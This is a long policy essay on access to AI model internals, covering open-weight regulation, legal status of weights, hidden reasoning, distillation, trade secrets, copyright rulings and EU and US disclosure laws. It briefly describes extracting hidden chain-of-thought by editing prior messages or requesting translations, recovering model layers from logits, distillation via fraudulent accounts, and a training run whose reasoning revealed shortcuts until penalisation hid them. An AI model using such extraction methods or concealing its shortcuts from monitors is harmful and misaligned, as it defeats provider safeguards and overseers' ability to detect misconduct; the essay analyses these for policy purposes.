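The letter overstates the similarity between open models and open-source software. Programmers can read source code, find a mistake and correct it, and users then install the correction. Nobody can find a dangerous ability by reading a model's weights, and a person who wants that ability will not install an update that removes it. Openness still helps safety, because outsiders can test the model and develop better methods for examining it. But Amodei is right that this does not show whether a given release helps defenders more than attackers. The answer may well differ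 between software, where defenders can repair flaws quickly, and biology, where they can't.

Amodei proposes testing every sufficiently capable model before release, whether open or closed, and exempting weaker models developed by start-ups and universities. The case for testing is strongest for open-weight models, because a company can do little about a problem it finds after release.

The public would learn fairly little from another release of weights from a model like Kimi, since researchers already have several such models that they can barely afford to run. More fully open models like Olmo 3 would help more, because researchers can also study their training, and they need not be powerful enough to be dangerous. Adapting Neuronpedia's tools to larger models would also help, without anyone having to release new weights. Neither more fully open models nor the adapted tools would let an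 outsider check what Anthropic reports about Claude.

### What Washington has done

A reported White House plan would exempt open models from the kind of testing that Amodei wants. After an executive order on 2 June 2026, the White House drew up a voluntary framework for reviewing the cybersecurity risks of advanced models. In August, three people familiar with the plan said it would not apply to open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, 2026). *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes the reported exemption as covering models made by US companies.

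There is a reasonable case for starting with the leading closed models, because they are the most capable. Reviewing one may also give the government some months' notice of what open models will soon be able to do. But under a voluntary scheme with this exemption, nobody has to act on that notice, and an open model's developer has only one chance to do so, before release.

The public cannot check the details, because the government has not published them. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the framework was still secret in September. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups asked for the framework to be published, and that open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview given to large companies.

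Chinese open-weight models have faced more pressure. In July, officials were reportedly considering barring American companies from using them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to hold them to the same standards as American models, although detailed standards for American models did not yet exist. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer treated Chinese companies' use of distillation as a form of theft. In September, Mozilla wrote that Washington had debated a ban and decided against it.

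The government has since put pressure on the developers instead of the files. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an export rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies based in China. The rule may slow the training of the next Chinese model, but it cannot affect copies of Kimi that people already have. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) similarly argues that export controls work only at certain chokepoints, since developers lose control of weights once they publish them.

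Companies that use open models still expect, or at least want to prevent, further attempts to restrict them. On 2 December, Dille reported in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (2026) on an appeal by the Business Software Alliance, which cited benefits across many industries, including lower costs.

### Are weights speech?

Any law against publishing weights would face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. The argument goes back to Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student who in the 1990s wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. Export rules required him to get permission from the State Department, which refused it for both the program's source code and the paper describing it. Bernstein sued and won. A federal appeals court reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas to one another, much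 as mathematicians use equations.

The court later withdrew that opinion so that more judges could hear the case, and the government settled before they ruled. Other courts still adopted the opinion's reasoning, but that reasoning does not protect every program. In 2001 another appeals court accepted that code for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against distributing it.

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights, unlike source code, are not generally protected speech. People write source code partly for other people to read, but even an expert learns nothing from looking at billions of weights, whose main use is to make a computer do something. People can learn from weights by experimenting on them, but Rozenshtein argues that this does not make weights speech. He cites the legal scholar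 Orin Kerr's observation that the best way to teach somebody how a padlock works is to hand over a padlock, and replies that if this made padlocks speech, everything would be speech.

Interpretability research complicates this argument but does not refute it. As researchers learn to translate more of a model's weights into words, the claim that weights convey nothing to people becomes less true. But people would still download the weights mostly to run the model, and they would read the translation rather than the file. Rozenshtein accepts that users may have a right to use language models, but replies that most of them use closed products and don't need the weights. That answer works better for someone who wants help with an email than for a scientist who wants to change a model's activations, which no closed product allows.

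Other lawyers disagree. One essay in Lawfare, which also published Rozenshtein's article, argues that language models have a clear claim to be "pure speech" because they are made from human expression, and that laws restricting them should face the strictest review. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a middle position, accepting that the First Amendment may sometimes limit the regulation of weights but arguing that safety laws can still be constitutional.

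A restriction on open release could face a First Amendment challenge even if weights are not speech. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They still classify limits on open release as a prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before publishing. American courts are especially suspicious of such requirements. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the status of weights unclear but recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections.

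## How do companies keep internals private, and who owns them?

The companies behind Claude, Gemini and GPT-6 have not published those models' weights, and they withhold most of what the models compute. They keep this information private partly by technical means and partly through contracts with customers and staff. Copyright plays a smaller part than one might expect, because it is doubtful that anyone holds a copyright in the weights.

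### Weights, activations and probabilities

Companies keep the weights on guarded servers. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in 2023, it also withheld the model's size, hardware and training data. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) recounts that OpenAI gave competition and safety as its reasons. Large models are expensive to train, and they are easier to attack when more is known about them. A stolen copy would also escape the company's monitoring, just as a released one does. Without the weights, outsiders cannot edit a model or keep a fixed version of it.

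The same reasons apply to activations, and without them outsiders cannot use probes, activation patching or autoencoders on a closed model.

Providers used to share more of their models' output probabilities. In March 2024, two studies showed that these revealed design details the companies had kept secret. A model computes its scores for perhaps 100,000 tokens from a much shorter list of numbers, its final activation. This leaves a pattern in the scores that researchers could use to work out the list's length. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) estimated the length at about 4,096 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. With OpenAI's approval, Carlini and colleagues also recovered the whole final layer of two small, older OpenAI models for under $20, and later deleted the data.

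The final layer is only a small part of a model, and recovering it does not reveal what the model knows. OpenAI and Google still changed their interfaces to make the method harder or more expensive to use. Finlayson and colleagues had hoped providers would leave this opening, because customers could use it to check which model was answering them and detect unannounced updates. Such checks would have eased the versioning problem that makes closed models hard to study.

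The probabilities that remain available still reveal some information. Fedzechkina and colleagues trained probes that beat chance using only the twenty highest scores and as few as 100 data points.

### How reasoning came to be hidden

OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, wrote a long chain of thought before answering, but users saw only a summary written by a model. OpenAI explained in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that it wanted to monitor the raw text, for example for signs that a model was manipulating its user. Monitoring works only if the model writes freely, so OpenAI could not train the reasoning to follow its policies, and the raw text might therefore contain things the company did not want users to see. OpenAI also cited user experience and competitive advantage, and admitted that hiding the text had disadvantages. A later OpenAI guide, *Better performance from reasoning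 models using the Responses API*, gives the reason simply as "for safety".

Developers paid for the hidden text all the same, which Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, called frustrating.

Other companies showed more at first. DeepSeek displayed R1's full reasoning, a popular feature that put pressure on Western companies, according to *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025). Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro showed its raw reasoning too. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, but the Claude 4 models returned summaries, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*.

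Google also replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro's raw reasoning with summaries, and developers objected. One wrote on Google's forum that it was impossible to diagnose faults without the raw text, according to VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind*. Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google DeepMind, replied that the change was "purely cosmetic" and that very few users of the Gemini app read the reasoning. He accepted that the raw reasoning was useful to developers and said Google could explore restoring it in its developer tool.

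In 2026, developers who use these models through a paid interface get the following:

| Model | Reasoning that a developer receives |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | A summary on request, and an encrypted copy |
| Gemini 3 series (closed) | An optional summary and an encrypted copy |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (closed) | A summary on request, and an encrypted copy |
| gpt-oss (open-weight) | The raw text |

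A developer can send the encrypted copy of the reasoning back with the next message so that the model can continue from it, but only the company can read it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* adds that some customers may have to verify their organisation before they can get summaries. *Gemini の思考*, a Japanese edition of Google's documentation, describes Google's arrangement. Google Cloud's *思考モード* also says that Agent Studio users can see the whole thinking process, but doesn't make clear whether that means the raw text. OpenAI offers raw reasoning only with its open-weight models, as its *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains.

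Anthropic has become the strictest of the three in some respects. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no display setting returns the raw chain of thought. Developers can get a summary written by a different model, but the newest models omit it by default. Customers pay for the full reasoning whether or not they receive the summary, and several models may refuse a request to print their reasoning in the answer. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna describes looking for Claude's reasoning in the logs of a coding session and finding a 600-character encrypted signature instead of text.

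### Does hiding it withhold an explanation?

*Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* argues that companies that hide a model's reasoning are deciding whether the people who depend on it may understand it. A user or auditor who had the raw text could look for the step where an answer went wrong. If the company releases only a summary, they also have to trust that the summary is accurate, because nobody outside the company can compare it with the original.

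In an example from OpenAI's documentation, a model is asked for the capital of France and answers with one plain sentence. According to the summary of its reasoning, the model thought of adding a hint of Paris's charm. A reader cannot tell whether the model wrote anything about charm in its reasoning or the summariser made it up.

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, doubts that users have lost much. He told VentureBeat that most people cannot understand the raw reasoning text, and that R1 produces 30 pages of "pseudo-English" for a simple planning problem. He also cites experiments in which models trained on false reasoning with correct answers solved problems as well as models trained on carefully chosen reasoning. Reasoning text can therefore help a model reach an answer without describing how it got there. He expects summaries to be easier to read but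 questions how well they reflect what the model did.

This is a good reason not to treat raw reasoning as a complete explanation, but it can still be useful, for example, to a developer who only wants to know whether the model misread a file. It can also contain evidence of misconduct, as in the Gemini training run where the reasoning explicitly described the model's shortcuts until Google accidentally penalised such descriptions.

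That accident supports OpenAI's case for leaving the reasoning untrained, but it is not a reason to keep the reasoning from an auditor who has promised confidentiality. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* proposes full access for safety researchers, regulators and businesses with critical applications, but not necessarily for everyone. This would answer most of the safety objection. The commercial objection is harder to answer, at least for business customers, because a competitor can pose as one.

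### The dispute over distillation

Distillation is common and often uncontroversial. Companies distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) recounts Elon Musk's testimony that AI companies generally distil one another's models. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's models on a large scale without permission.

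In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, the company accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities:

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, and replies that avoid censored subjects |
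| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, computer use and vision; later, Claude's reasoning |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Outsiders cannot check the evidence Anthropic used to identify the developers, which came mainly from data about the requests and sometimes from partners' reports.

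Reasoning is especially valuable for distillation. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic tested this by training models on the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8. A model trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, and one trained on summaries scored 71.8 percent. Hiding the raw text helps, but a competitor can still learn a good deal from summaries. How much depends on what the model would have scored without training on either.

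#### The October measures

Anthropic encrypts Claude's reasoning, but a user could still get Claude to print it by editing the earlier part of the conversation. With each new message, a developer sends the whole conversation back to Anthropic, including the encrypted reasoning, which the server decrypts for Claude to use. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes the fix. The server now checks whether the instructions, tools and messages before the reasoning have changed since Claude produced it. If they have, the server returns an error or, if the developer chooses, drops the reasoning.

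On some models, only the account that created a piece of reasoning, or a linked account, can use it. This check applies to every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but on four other models it applies only to accounts opened since 31 August 2026. Anthropic notes that the check also protects private information if a transcript leaks.

Anthropic added a classifier that blocks attempts to extract a model's reasoning, such as by asking the model to translate it into another language. According to 许, the classifier wrongly blocks less than 0.1 percent of requests. Accounts that keep trying face tighter limits, and since 24 September Anthropic has charged for the requests it blocks. It has banned tens of thousands of accounts and says it gave up meaningful revenue by turning distillers away.

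Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) reports early evidence that these methods cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. Only Anthropic can see the traffic behind this figure, and the figure presumably leaves out any distillers the company failed to detect.

The measures also affect legitimate users. Developers who shorten old messages or change a model's tools partway through a task may have to rewrite their software. On the affected models, researchers can no longer alter an earlier message and see how Claude continues from the same reasoning.

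#### How much does it matter?

Anthropic's main stated concern is that distilled models approach the abilities of the best models without comparable safeguards. For example, it says Zhipu, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models, distilled the cyber capabilities of leading American models. OpenAI and Google are also concerned about copying, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026).

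If Anthropic is right that Chinese progress depends in significant part on distillation, some of the best open models owe part of their ability to closed ones. How much they owe is uncertain. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that training on a stronger model's answers is difficult and sometimes makes the weaker model worse. Sokhansanj observes that DeepSeek had far fewer exchanges with Claude than the other two companies, yet makes some of China's most powerful models. He wants the US government to study how much distillation contributes before it adopts stronger measures.

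*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the US government had no comprehensive policy on distillation by mid-October. A defence bill in the Senate would bar the Pentagon from using many Chinese models, along with models substantially derived from them by distillation or other means. An American company that distilled a Chinese model could therefore lose military customers.

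### Contracts with customers and staff

Companies also use contracts to restrict what customers do with the information their servers return. The terms of service of OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from reverse engineering their models or using the outputs to build competing ones. The rules against reverse engineering can discourage research meant to inform the public. Carlini and colleagues had OpenAI's approval before they extracted anything, but a researcher without approval risks losing their account.

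Staff sign confidentiality agreements, which companies justify as protection for trade secrets. These agreements stop people who have seen a model's internals from telling outsiders about them. In 2024 it became public that OpenAI had also asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. After an outcry, OpenAI dropped the threat and released most former employees from the promise. American law still lets an employee disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law.

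### Trade secrets

Trade secret law is well suited to a company that sells access to a model while hiding how it works. In the United States and the European Union, the law protects information that is valuable because it is not generally known, as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Model weights kept on a secure server fit this description well. The owner does not have to register anything, and the protection has no fixed end date.

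Trade secret protection ends when the information becomes public, so a company that publishes a model's weights gives up any claim that they are secret. After a leak, the company can still sue the person responsible, but it may lose protection against everyone else once the file has spread widely. The law also lets competitors discover a secret independently, or by taking apart a product they obtained lawfully. This is one reason companies ban reverse engineering in their contracts.

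Sokhansanj argues that distillation is not theft of a trade secret under current American law, because anyone with an account can get ordinary outputs. The best counterargument is that distillers use thousands of coordinated accounts to learn more than a normal customer could. In *Compulife v. Newman*, an appeals court let a similar claim proceed against a company accused of copying insurance quotes from a website on a large scale. But that case involved a private database and allegations of copied software code.

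In July 2026, Sokhansanj accepted that the answer would change if distillers could obtain full hidden reasoning, but saw no evidence that they could. Anthropic has since described how users could make Claude print that reasoning. Text that a company encrypts and refuses to show is easier to defend as a secret than an ordinary reply, so Anthropic's defences may also strengthen its legal position.

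Sokhansanj thinks computer fraud law is more promising. Since a 2021 Supreme Court ruling, a customer generally doesn't commit computer fraud merely by breaking the terms of service, but a distiller who uses false accounts to get around a ban might.

### Copyright in weights, and what a licence grants

Copyright protects works that people create, and American law does not accept an AI system as an author. Engineers write the training code, which copyright protects, and choose the data. But an automatic procedure calculated Kimi K3.1 Pro's three trillion weights, and no person chose any of their values. A company could argue that its engineers' decisions shaped the weights much as a photographer's decisions shape a picture, though the comparison is imperfect because nobody can foresee the weights the way a photographer can foresee a picture. Meta assumed it held a copyright in its leaked LLaMA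 weights when it sent takedown requests for them, but that copyright may not exist.

Developers still publish open weights under licences modelled on those for software. OpenAI released gpt-oss under the Apache 2.0 licence and DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence. Both licences let anyone use, copy, change and sell the model, provided they keep certain notices. Meta's more restrictive Llama licences prohibit some uses, and they required companies that already had more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission.

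If nobody owns a copyright in the weights, these conditions may work only as a contract, which would bind a person who accepted them but perhaps not someone who got the file from a third party. A licence also cannot grant rights that the developer doesn't have, including rights in any copyrighted text the model has memorised.

### Who owns a memorised song?

Copyright does not cover facts, so nobody can own the fact that the Colosseum is in Rome. It does cover song lyrics, which still belong to the songwriter or publisher even when a model can recite them. In November 2025, two courts reached different conclusions about whether a model trained on a work contains a copy of it.

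GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, which ChatGPT had reproduced largely word for word in response to simple prompts. OpenAI argued that its models do not store particular texts but reflect what they learned from the training data as a whole, and that users are responsible for what they generate. The Munich Regional Court rejected both arguments. It reasoned that texts this long could not have matched by chance, so the model's weights must contain the lyrics. It held that this counts as copying even though the weights are only numbers. The German exception for text and data mining did not apply, because it permits copies made for analysis but not lasting storage of a whole work.

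The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its main claim about training because it could not show that the training took place in Britain. It still argued that the model itself was an "infringing copy" brought into the country. The High Court accepted that something intangible, such as a file of weights, can be an infringing copy, but only if it contains a copy of the work. The judge found that Stable Diffusion's weights do not store Getty's pictures and never did. Getty won only a limited trademark claim over watermarks that appeared in some generated images.

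The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. The Munich court examined near-verbatim lyrics, while the London court had to decide whether the model as a whole was a copy, without comparable evidence about particular pictures. A model can memorise a few works that appear often in its training data and learn only general patterns from the rest. The two countries' laws also differ. OpenAI could appeal the German ruling, and the London judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the question of infringing copies.

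GEMA won without seeing the weights because ChatGPT's replies were enough to convince the court. Such evidence is available only for text that a model will output. If a model has memorised a passage but refuses to output it, finding that out could require access to its internals.

If higher courts adopt the Munich reasoning, a person who downloads an open-weight model that has memorised a song might also be copying the song, whatever the model's licence permits.

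### What courts have ordered open

Lawsuits have given some outsiders access to material that companies would not have published. American courts require each side in a case to hand over relevant evidence, and the judge can limit who sees it. In a suit by a group of authors against OpenAI, the two sides agreed in 2024 that the authors' representatives could examine the company's training data at its San Francisco office. They had to sign a confidentiality agreement and use a secured computer with no internet connection, and they could not bring recording devices.

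*The New York Times* and other newspapers also searched OpenAI's training data for their articles, using virtual machines that the company provided. In November 2024, OpenAI engineers accidentally erased search results from one of these machines. The company recovered much of the data, but without the original file names and folders, so the newspapers' lawyers could not use it to show where OpenAI had used the articles. The lawyers said they had no reason to think the deletion was deliberate.

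A year later, a magistrate judge in the same litigation ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that this invaded its users' privacy, but the judge thought removing those details and restricting access gave users enough protection.

These orders covered training data and conversations, not activations. They gave access to lawyers and the experts they hired, who may use what they see only for the case. The public learns their findings only through an open hearing, an unredacted court filing or a judgment, and a settlement can prevent such disclosure.

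## What must developers disclose by law?

A court order to open OpenAI's files helps only the people who are suing. Several laws now require disclosure without a lawsuit, but nearly all of it consists of documents about a model:

| Duty | Who receives the information | What they receive | Does it reach the internals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, training summary | Public | An outline of the training data | No |
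| California's SB 53 | Public | A safety framework, and a report on each new model | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Public | Nearly the same as in California | No |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Person affected | An explanation of how a system used their data | No |
| EU AI Act, right to explanation | Person affected | The system's role in a decision and the main reasons for it | No |
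| California's SB 53, confidential reports | State officials | Risk summaries and incident reports | No |
| EU AI Act, documentation | Regulators | Technical documents on request | Only describes them |
| EU AI Act, evaluations | European Commission | Access to the model for testing | Possibly |

### What the public gets

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models, including large language models, to publish a summary of the content they trained on. In the European Commission's template, companies list the main datasets and, for text copied from the web, the top 10 percent of sites by the amount taken. They do not have to list individual works. A songwriter might learn that a company copied a lyrics site, but not whether the company took her song or the model memorised it.

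The EU disclosure duty began in August 2025, but developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models released before then, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-4.1, the model behind the second GPTKB database, in April 2025, so the later deadline applies to it. California also requires developers to post documentation about their training data, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025).

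California's AI safety law, SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Those larger developers must publish a framework describing how they test for catastrophic risks, what they do about them and how they use outside assessors. With each new model, they must also publish a report summarising the results. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an archive of AI laws.

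The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The law therefore does not require a company to report that its model gives worse medical advice to women.

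SB 53's provisions on model weights deal only with security. Large developers must describe how they protect unreleased weights from theft, and they must report any theft that leads to death or injury. The law does not require developers to let anyone examine the weights.

Companies may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The company initially decides what to redact, and readers cannot judge that decision.

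The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. This gives companies a reason to be careful. But if a company reports that its probes found no sign of deception, outsiders still cannot repeat the test.

New York's duties are almost word for word the same as California's, as the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) shows. One difference is that New York requires developers to describe their practices "in detail". Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the governor signed the original act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and that most of the amendments brought it into line with California's law. Illinois has since passed a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

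### What an affected person gets

An Austrian woman, identified in court papers as CK, wanted a €10-a-month mobile phone contract. The phone company refused because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically rated her a poor risk. When she asked how it had reached that rating, the agency told her that it had given certain facts about her equal weight. It also sent her a score indicating very good credit. The data protection authority ordered a proper explanation, and the agency replied that the rest was a trade secret.

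An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought CK should get the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned her on each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers. With these she could have checked the calculation. The court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what the GDPR required.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that people subject to automated decisions have a "genuine right to an explanation". Some scholars had argued since 2017 that the GDPR contained no such right, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts. The company using the system must explain, in plain language, the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, however complex the system is. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people could not understand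 either.

The judges suggested it might be enough to tell CK how much the result would have changed if her data had been different. If the agency had used a different score from the one it sent her, it would also have to explain the difference.

In the EU, a company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person requesting access may see. Austria had a rule that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, but the CJEU held that EU law does not allow such a rule. In California, by contrast, the company decides what to redact.

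On this reasoning, a bank that gave an applicant all the weights of a language model would not have explained its decision. The ruling gives people a right to understand a decision, but not to inspect the model. It applies to decisions that a machine makes alone and that have serious effects. The CJEU had already held in 2023 that a credit score can count as such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

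#### The AI Act's right to explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act goes further in one respect, because it also applies when a person makes the final decision with a system's help. It covers systems for uses the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring, education, welfare and credit. A person who believes that such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organisation that used the system for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

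It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. In July 2026, the EU amended the Act to postpone the main rules on listed high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Council of the EU, 2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter, which kept the original date, so read literally, the Act has given people this right since August. But the postponed rules include the one that determines which systems are high-risk. A company could argue that no system is legally high-risk until that rule applies, and the amendment does not settle the point.

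The amendment also exempts systems that are already on the market when the high-risk rules begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A private employer that still uses an unchanged 2026 system in 2029 might therefore not have to give a rejected applicant an explanation under Article 86, although the GDPR could still apply.

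### What regulators can demand

Under the AI Act, the maker of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation and give it to regulators on request. It covers the model's architecture, the number of weights, the training methods and data, and the computing power and energy used. Makers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. A regulator could not learn from these documents what the weights contain.

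The European Commission can also ask for any further information it needs to check that a company is complying. If that is not enough, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model. It may request access through the ordinary paid interface or by other technical means, including the source code. The source code would show how the model runs, but the knowledge is in the weights. The phrase "technical means" could plausibly cover weights or activations, and this power to request access is the strongest legal route to a closed model's internals in any of these laws. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since August 2026. The EU's Code of Practice adds commitments on access for outside evaluators.

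California requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services a summary, every three months or on another reasonable schedule, of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. They must also report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life. The public cannot obtain these reports through a records request. From January 2027, the office will publish an annual summary with identifying details removed.

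SB 53 also protects some staff who report a serious danger to the authorities, so a company cannot use a confidentiality agreement to stop them. Such reports may be the most likely way for California to learn of a problem in a model's internals that the company would rather not mention. In New York, the Department of Financial Services can write further rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), so the state's requirements may grow.

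### One refused loan

Suppose a bank in the EU uses a closed language model to assess an application for an €8,000 loan. The bank's software sends the model the application form and six months of account statements, and asks for a score from 0 to 100. The model returns 52, and the software refuses the loan because the cutoff is 60.

#### What the applicant could obtain

The applicant could use the GDPR to get a copy of her data, including the score, and an explanation that meets the CJEU's standard. She would probably not need Article 86. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) points out that Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation, and the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive does. The directive entitles her to a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks. It also lets her give her view and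 ask a person to review the decision. Member states have had to apply the directive since 20 November 2026.

Neither law entitles her to the model's activations, and she would have little use for them. The bank's instructions to the model would help her more. If the bank had told the model to mark down applicants with irregular income, for example, she could object that she is a freelance translator with plenty of work booked.

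#### What the bank could obtain

The bank has its own instructions, the documents it sent, the score and perhaps a summary of the model's reasoning. The AI Act also requires the developer to tell business customers about the model's capabilities and limits. But the bank cannot see the raw reasoning or the activations. It therefore has to explain a decision whose most important step took place on another company's server.

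It can still run the kind of test that the CJEU suggested, by changing one detail and asking for a new score. The results might look like this:

| Change to the application | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52 | Refuse |
| Monthly income rises from €1,900 to €2,300 | 61 | Approve |
| Applicant cancels an unused credit card | 57 | Refuse |
| First name changes from Fatima to Claire | 60 | Approve |

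These invented figures show how much an outsider can learn without access to the model's internals. The applicant can see from the second row what would have got her the loan, and the last row gives her grounds for a discrimination complaint. The bank would have to run each version of the application several times, because a model's answers can vary, and use the same model version that refused her. If the provider has withdrawn that model version, nobody outside the provider can reconstruct the decision.

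The bank also chooses which changes to test. It might report the effect of changing an applicant's income but never test the effect of changing the name. A useful rule would therefore require the bank to make certain comparisons.

#### What the regulators could obtain

The national financial supervisor would normally supervise this bank, rather than the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists financial institutions among the exceptions to the AI Office's exclusive powers over AI systems. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that the EU postponed the rules for credit assessment, among other uses. From December 2027, the supervisor could demand documentation of a new scoring system's design, data and accuracy.

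The data protection authority can act sooner. The GDPR lets it demand all the information it needs from the bank and from any company that processes personal data on the bank's behalf. If the model's maker is such a company, the authority could argue that it needs the activations too. It would more likely start with the bank's other decisions, because thousands of scores could show whether the model rates women or immigrants lower than otherwise similar applicants, which an explanation of a single refusal cannot.

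#### What nobody could supply

If a court ordered the model's maker to explain how the model got from six months of statements to the number 52, the maker could record the activations and rerun the model with some of them changed. Even using every available method, it could not give a complete and faithful account.

The model's written reasoning might leave out what affected the score. Attribution graphs and natural language autoencoders are not complete or reliable enough to supply what is missing, especially for documents this long. The applicant wants to know which changes would have altered the result, and interpretability tools did not help with that kind of question in Karvonen and colleagues' tests.

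It would be especially hard to show whether the model had guessed her ethnicity from the shops on her statements and lowered her score because of it. A probe might detect the guess but not its effect on the score. Altering the activations would show whether the guess had an effect only if the developer had found every place where the model represents her ethnicity.

The law therefore requires an account of the principles "actually applied" by systems whose makers cannot fully state them. If a court read those words strictly, banks might have to stop using language models to score people. If it accepted a few what-if tests, banks could continue, and applicants would get a useful but incomplete explanation. The CJEU left that judgement to national courts.

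Górski proposes that companies should justify decisions instead of only explaining the technology. Companies often tell consumers too little, such as only that an AI system was involved, or too much, such as a list of mathematical weights. Górski compares the distinction between explanation and justification to the difference between how a judge reaches a conclusion and the legal reasons the judge gives for it. A justification would suit an applicant who wants to know whether the bank had a good reason to refuse her. But the bank could write a plausible justification for a score that depended on her first name, so the justification is useful only if someone also tests how the model behaves.

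A bank can avoid much of this difficulty by using a simpler model. In logistic regression, an older statistical method, each fact about the applicant has one weight, so anyone with some training can see how much each fact added to the result. The bank could use a language model to copy figures from the statements and a simple formula to score them. The applicant could then check the figures against her own records. According to Górski, financial institutions already often prefer simple methods because their staff find them easier to work with.

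### What companies disclose anyway

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures how much companies publish about their models. It scores them out of 100 on matters such as training data, computing power, risks and how people use the product. The average rose sharply in the second edition and then fell most of the way back:

| Edition | Companies or groups scored | Average | Highest | Lowest |
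|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 (Meta) | 12 (Amazon) |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 (BigCode, Hugging Face and ServiceNow) | 33 (Adept) |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40 | 95 (IBM) | 14 (Midjourney and xAI) |

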